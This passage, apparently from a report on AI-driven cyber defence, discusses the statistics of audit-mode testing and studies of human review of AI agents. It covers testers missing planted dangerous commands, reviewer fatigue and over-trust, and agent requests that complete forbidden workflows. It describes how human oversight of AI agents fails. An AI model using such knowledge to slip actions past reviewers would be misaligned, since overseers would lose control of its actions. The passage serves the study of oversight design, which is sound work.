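If a share e of the proposals is wrongful, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After n trials without an error, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. That is 1% after 300 error-free trials and 0.1% after 3,000. One error among the 300 would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

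The number of trials needed depends on the harm at stake. The busy server has a threshold of 83%, so isolating it is worthwhile if no more than 17% of isolations are wrong, and 17 trials without an error are enough. The account that runs an order system has a threshold of 99.5%, which requires about 600 trials without an error. A defence that proposes two such actions a month would need 25 years to complete that many. A vendor can pool results from many customers, but those results may not apply to a company with unusual systems.

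The trials also have to be independent. If one nightly backup causes 300 alerts and the defence handles them all correctly, that is closer to one trial than to 300. Until testing ends, the company goes without the faster response, which is a loss if the defence turns out to be good.

Error-free trials are weak evidence against rare, severe errors. If one action in 10,000 locked out the whole company and did a million units of harm, the average harm would be 100 units per action, enough to cancel the benefit of actions that each prevent 100 units. Yet a defence with this flaw would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without making the error.

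The 3/n rule assumes that future events will resemble the trials, but attackers can make that assumption false. An attacker who discovers a pattern of activity that makes the defence disable the wrong accounts can repeat it at will. A defence that errs on 0.1% of ordinary events could then err on close to 100% on the day of the attack. Kang and colleagues therefore require tests by people who play the attacker as well as results from audit mode.

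Audit mode also tests only the decision to act. It can't reveal that disabling a certain account breaks a machine, or that the undo script doesn't work, because the software never disables the account or runs the script.

### How well do people review an AI's proposals?

Human approval is the most common safeguard for strong actions, but people often approve things they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the commands of an AI coding agent. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one on the tester's screen. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

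An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human testers' review would have raised that to only 89.6%.

Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated check its default. The comparison leaves out how often the testers and the check refused safe commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

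Human reviewers can catch more unsafe requests when they see the context behind them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an AI agent's requests, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of these and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the original instructions and the earlier steps that made the request unsafe approved 24% and took 33 seconds, but they also refused 14% of the legitimate requests, compared with 8% in the first group.

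If security analysts behaved the same way and 10 of every 100 proposed isolations were wrongful, showing analysts the fuller evidence would stop about three more wrongful isolations but also block about five more justified ones. That would be worthwhile for the busy server but not for an office laptop. These figures are rough because only 20 volunteers saw each version of the screen.

Analysts in a real security team were more willing to overrule the AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant at a large university that investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not act on them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases and reused its text in 91% of them, but in 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended.

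The analysts sometimes knew things that the assistant couldn't look up. For example, the assistant was unsure about 15 alerts involving a tunnelling service, but the analysts closed them because students often run such services. The agent in the migration scenario also lacked this kind of local knowledge.

The analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, so their review may have prevented wrongful actions without catching missed attacks. It is unclear whether there were any to catch, because nobody checked the verdicts independently. The analysts also chose which cases to give the assistant and used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful.

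Review takes time as well. Banstola and colleagues measured a median of 11.5 minutes from opening a case in the assistant to closing it, including interruptions. *SENTINEL-RL* reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle from detection to human approval, but its breakdown includes no time for the person to decide.

A reliable defence can make its reviewers less careful. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that, in a simulated security centre, people who received correct advice early on often began to accept nearly all of the system's advice. Those who received wrong advice early on often kept overriding the system even after it improved. In a real defence, such overrides would block justified actions.

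Training may help people reject wrong AI advice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The cadets may also have differed from the public in ways other than training.

Asking for approval less often probably helps too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers' fatigue, argues that a reviewer asked for approval 500 times a day, rather than five, will end up approving a malicious action without reading it. This favours requiring approval only for strong actions and letting the software take mild ones alone. That division may also suit analysts. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 of them and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely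 human or fully automated.

A company can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the agent's real ones, blocking them from taking effect, and recording how many the reviewers reject. By the 3/n rule, a team that rejects all 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of similar errors. If the team approves most of them, the agent is in effect acting alone.

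Requiring approval can't prevent errors of omission when the software proposes nothing to approve. The email product in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) normally closes messages it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. For the trial, the researchers showed some analysts these messages too, and changed the verdict on some malicious emails to "harmless" to test whether anyone would notice. A company could also have analysts review a sample of the alerts its AI has closed, though this would take some of the time the AI was meant to save them.
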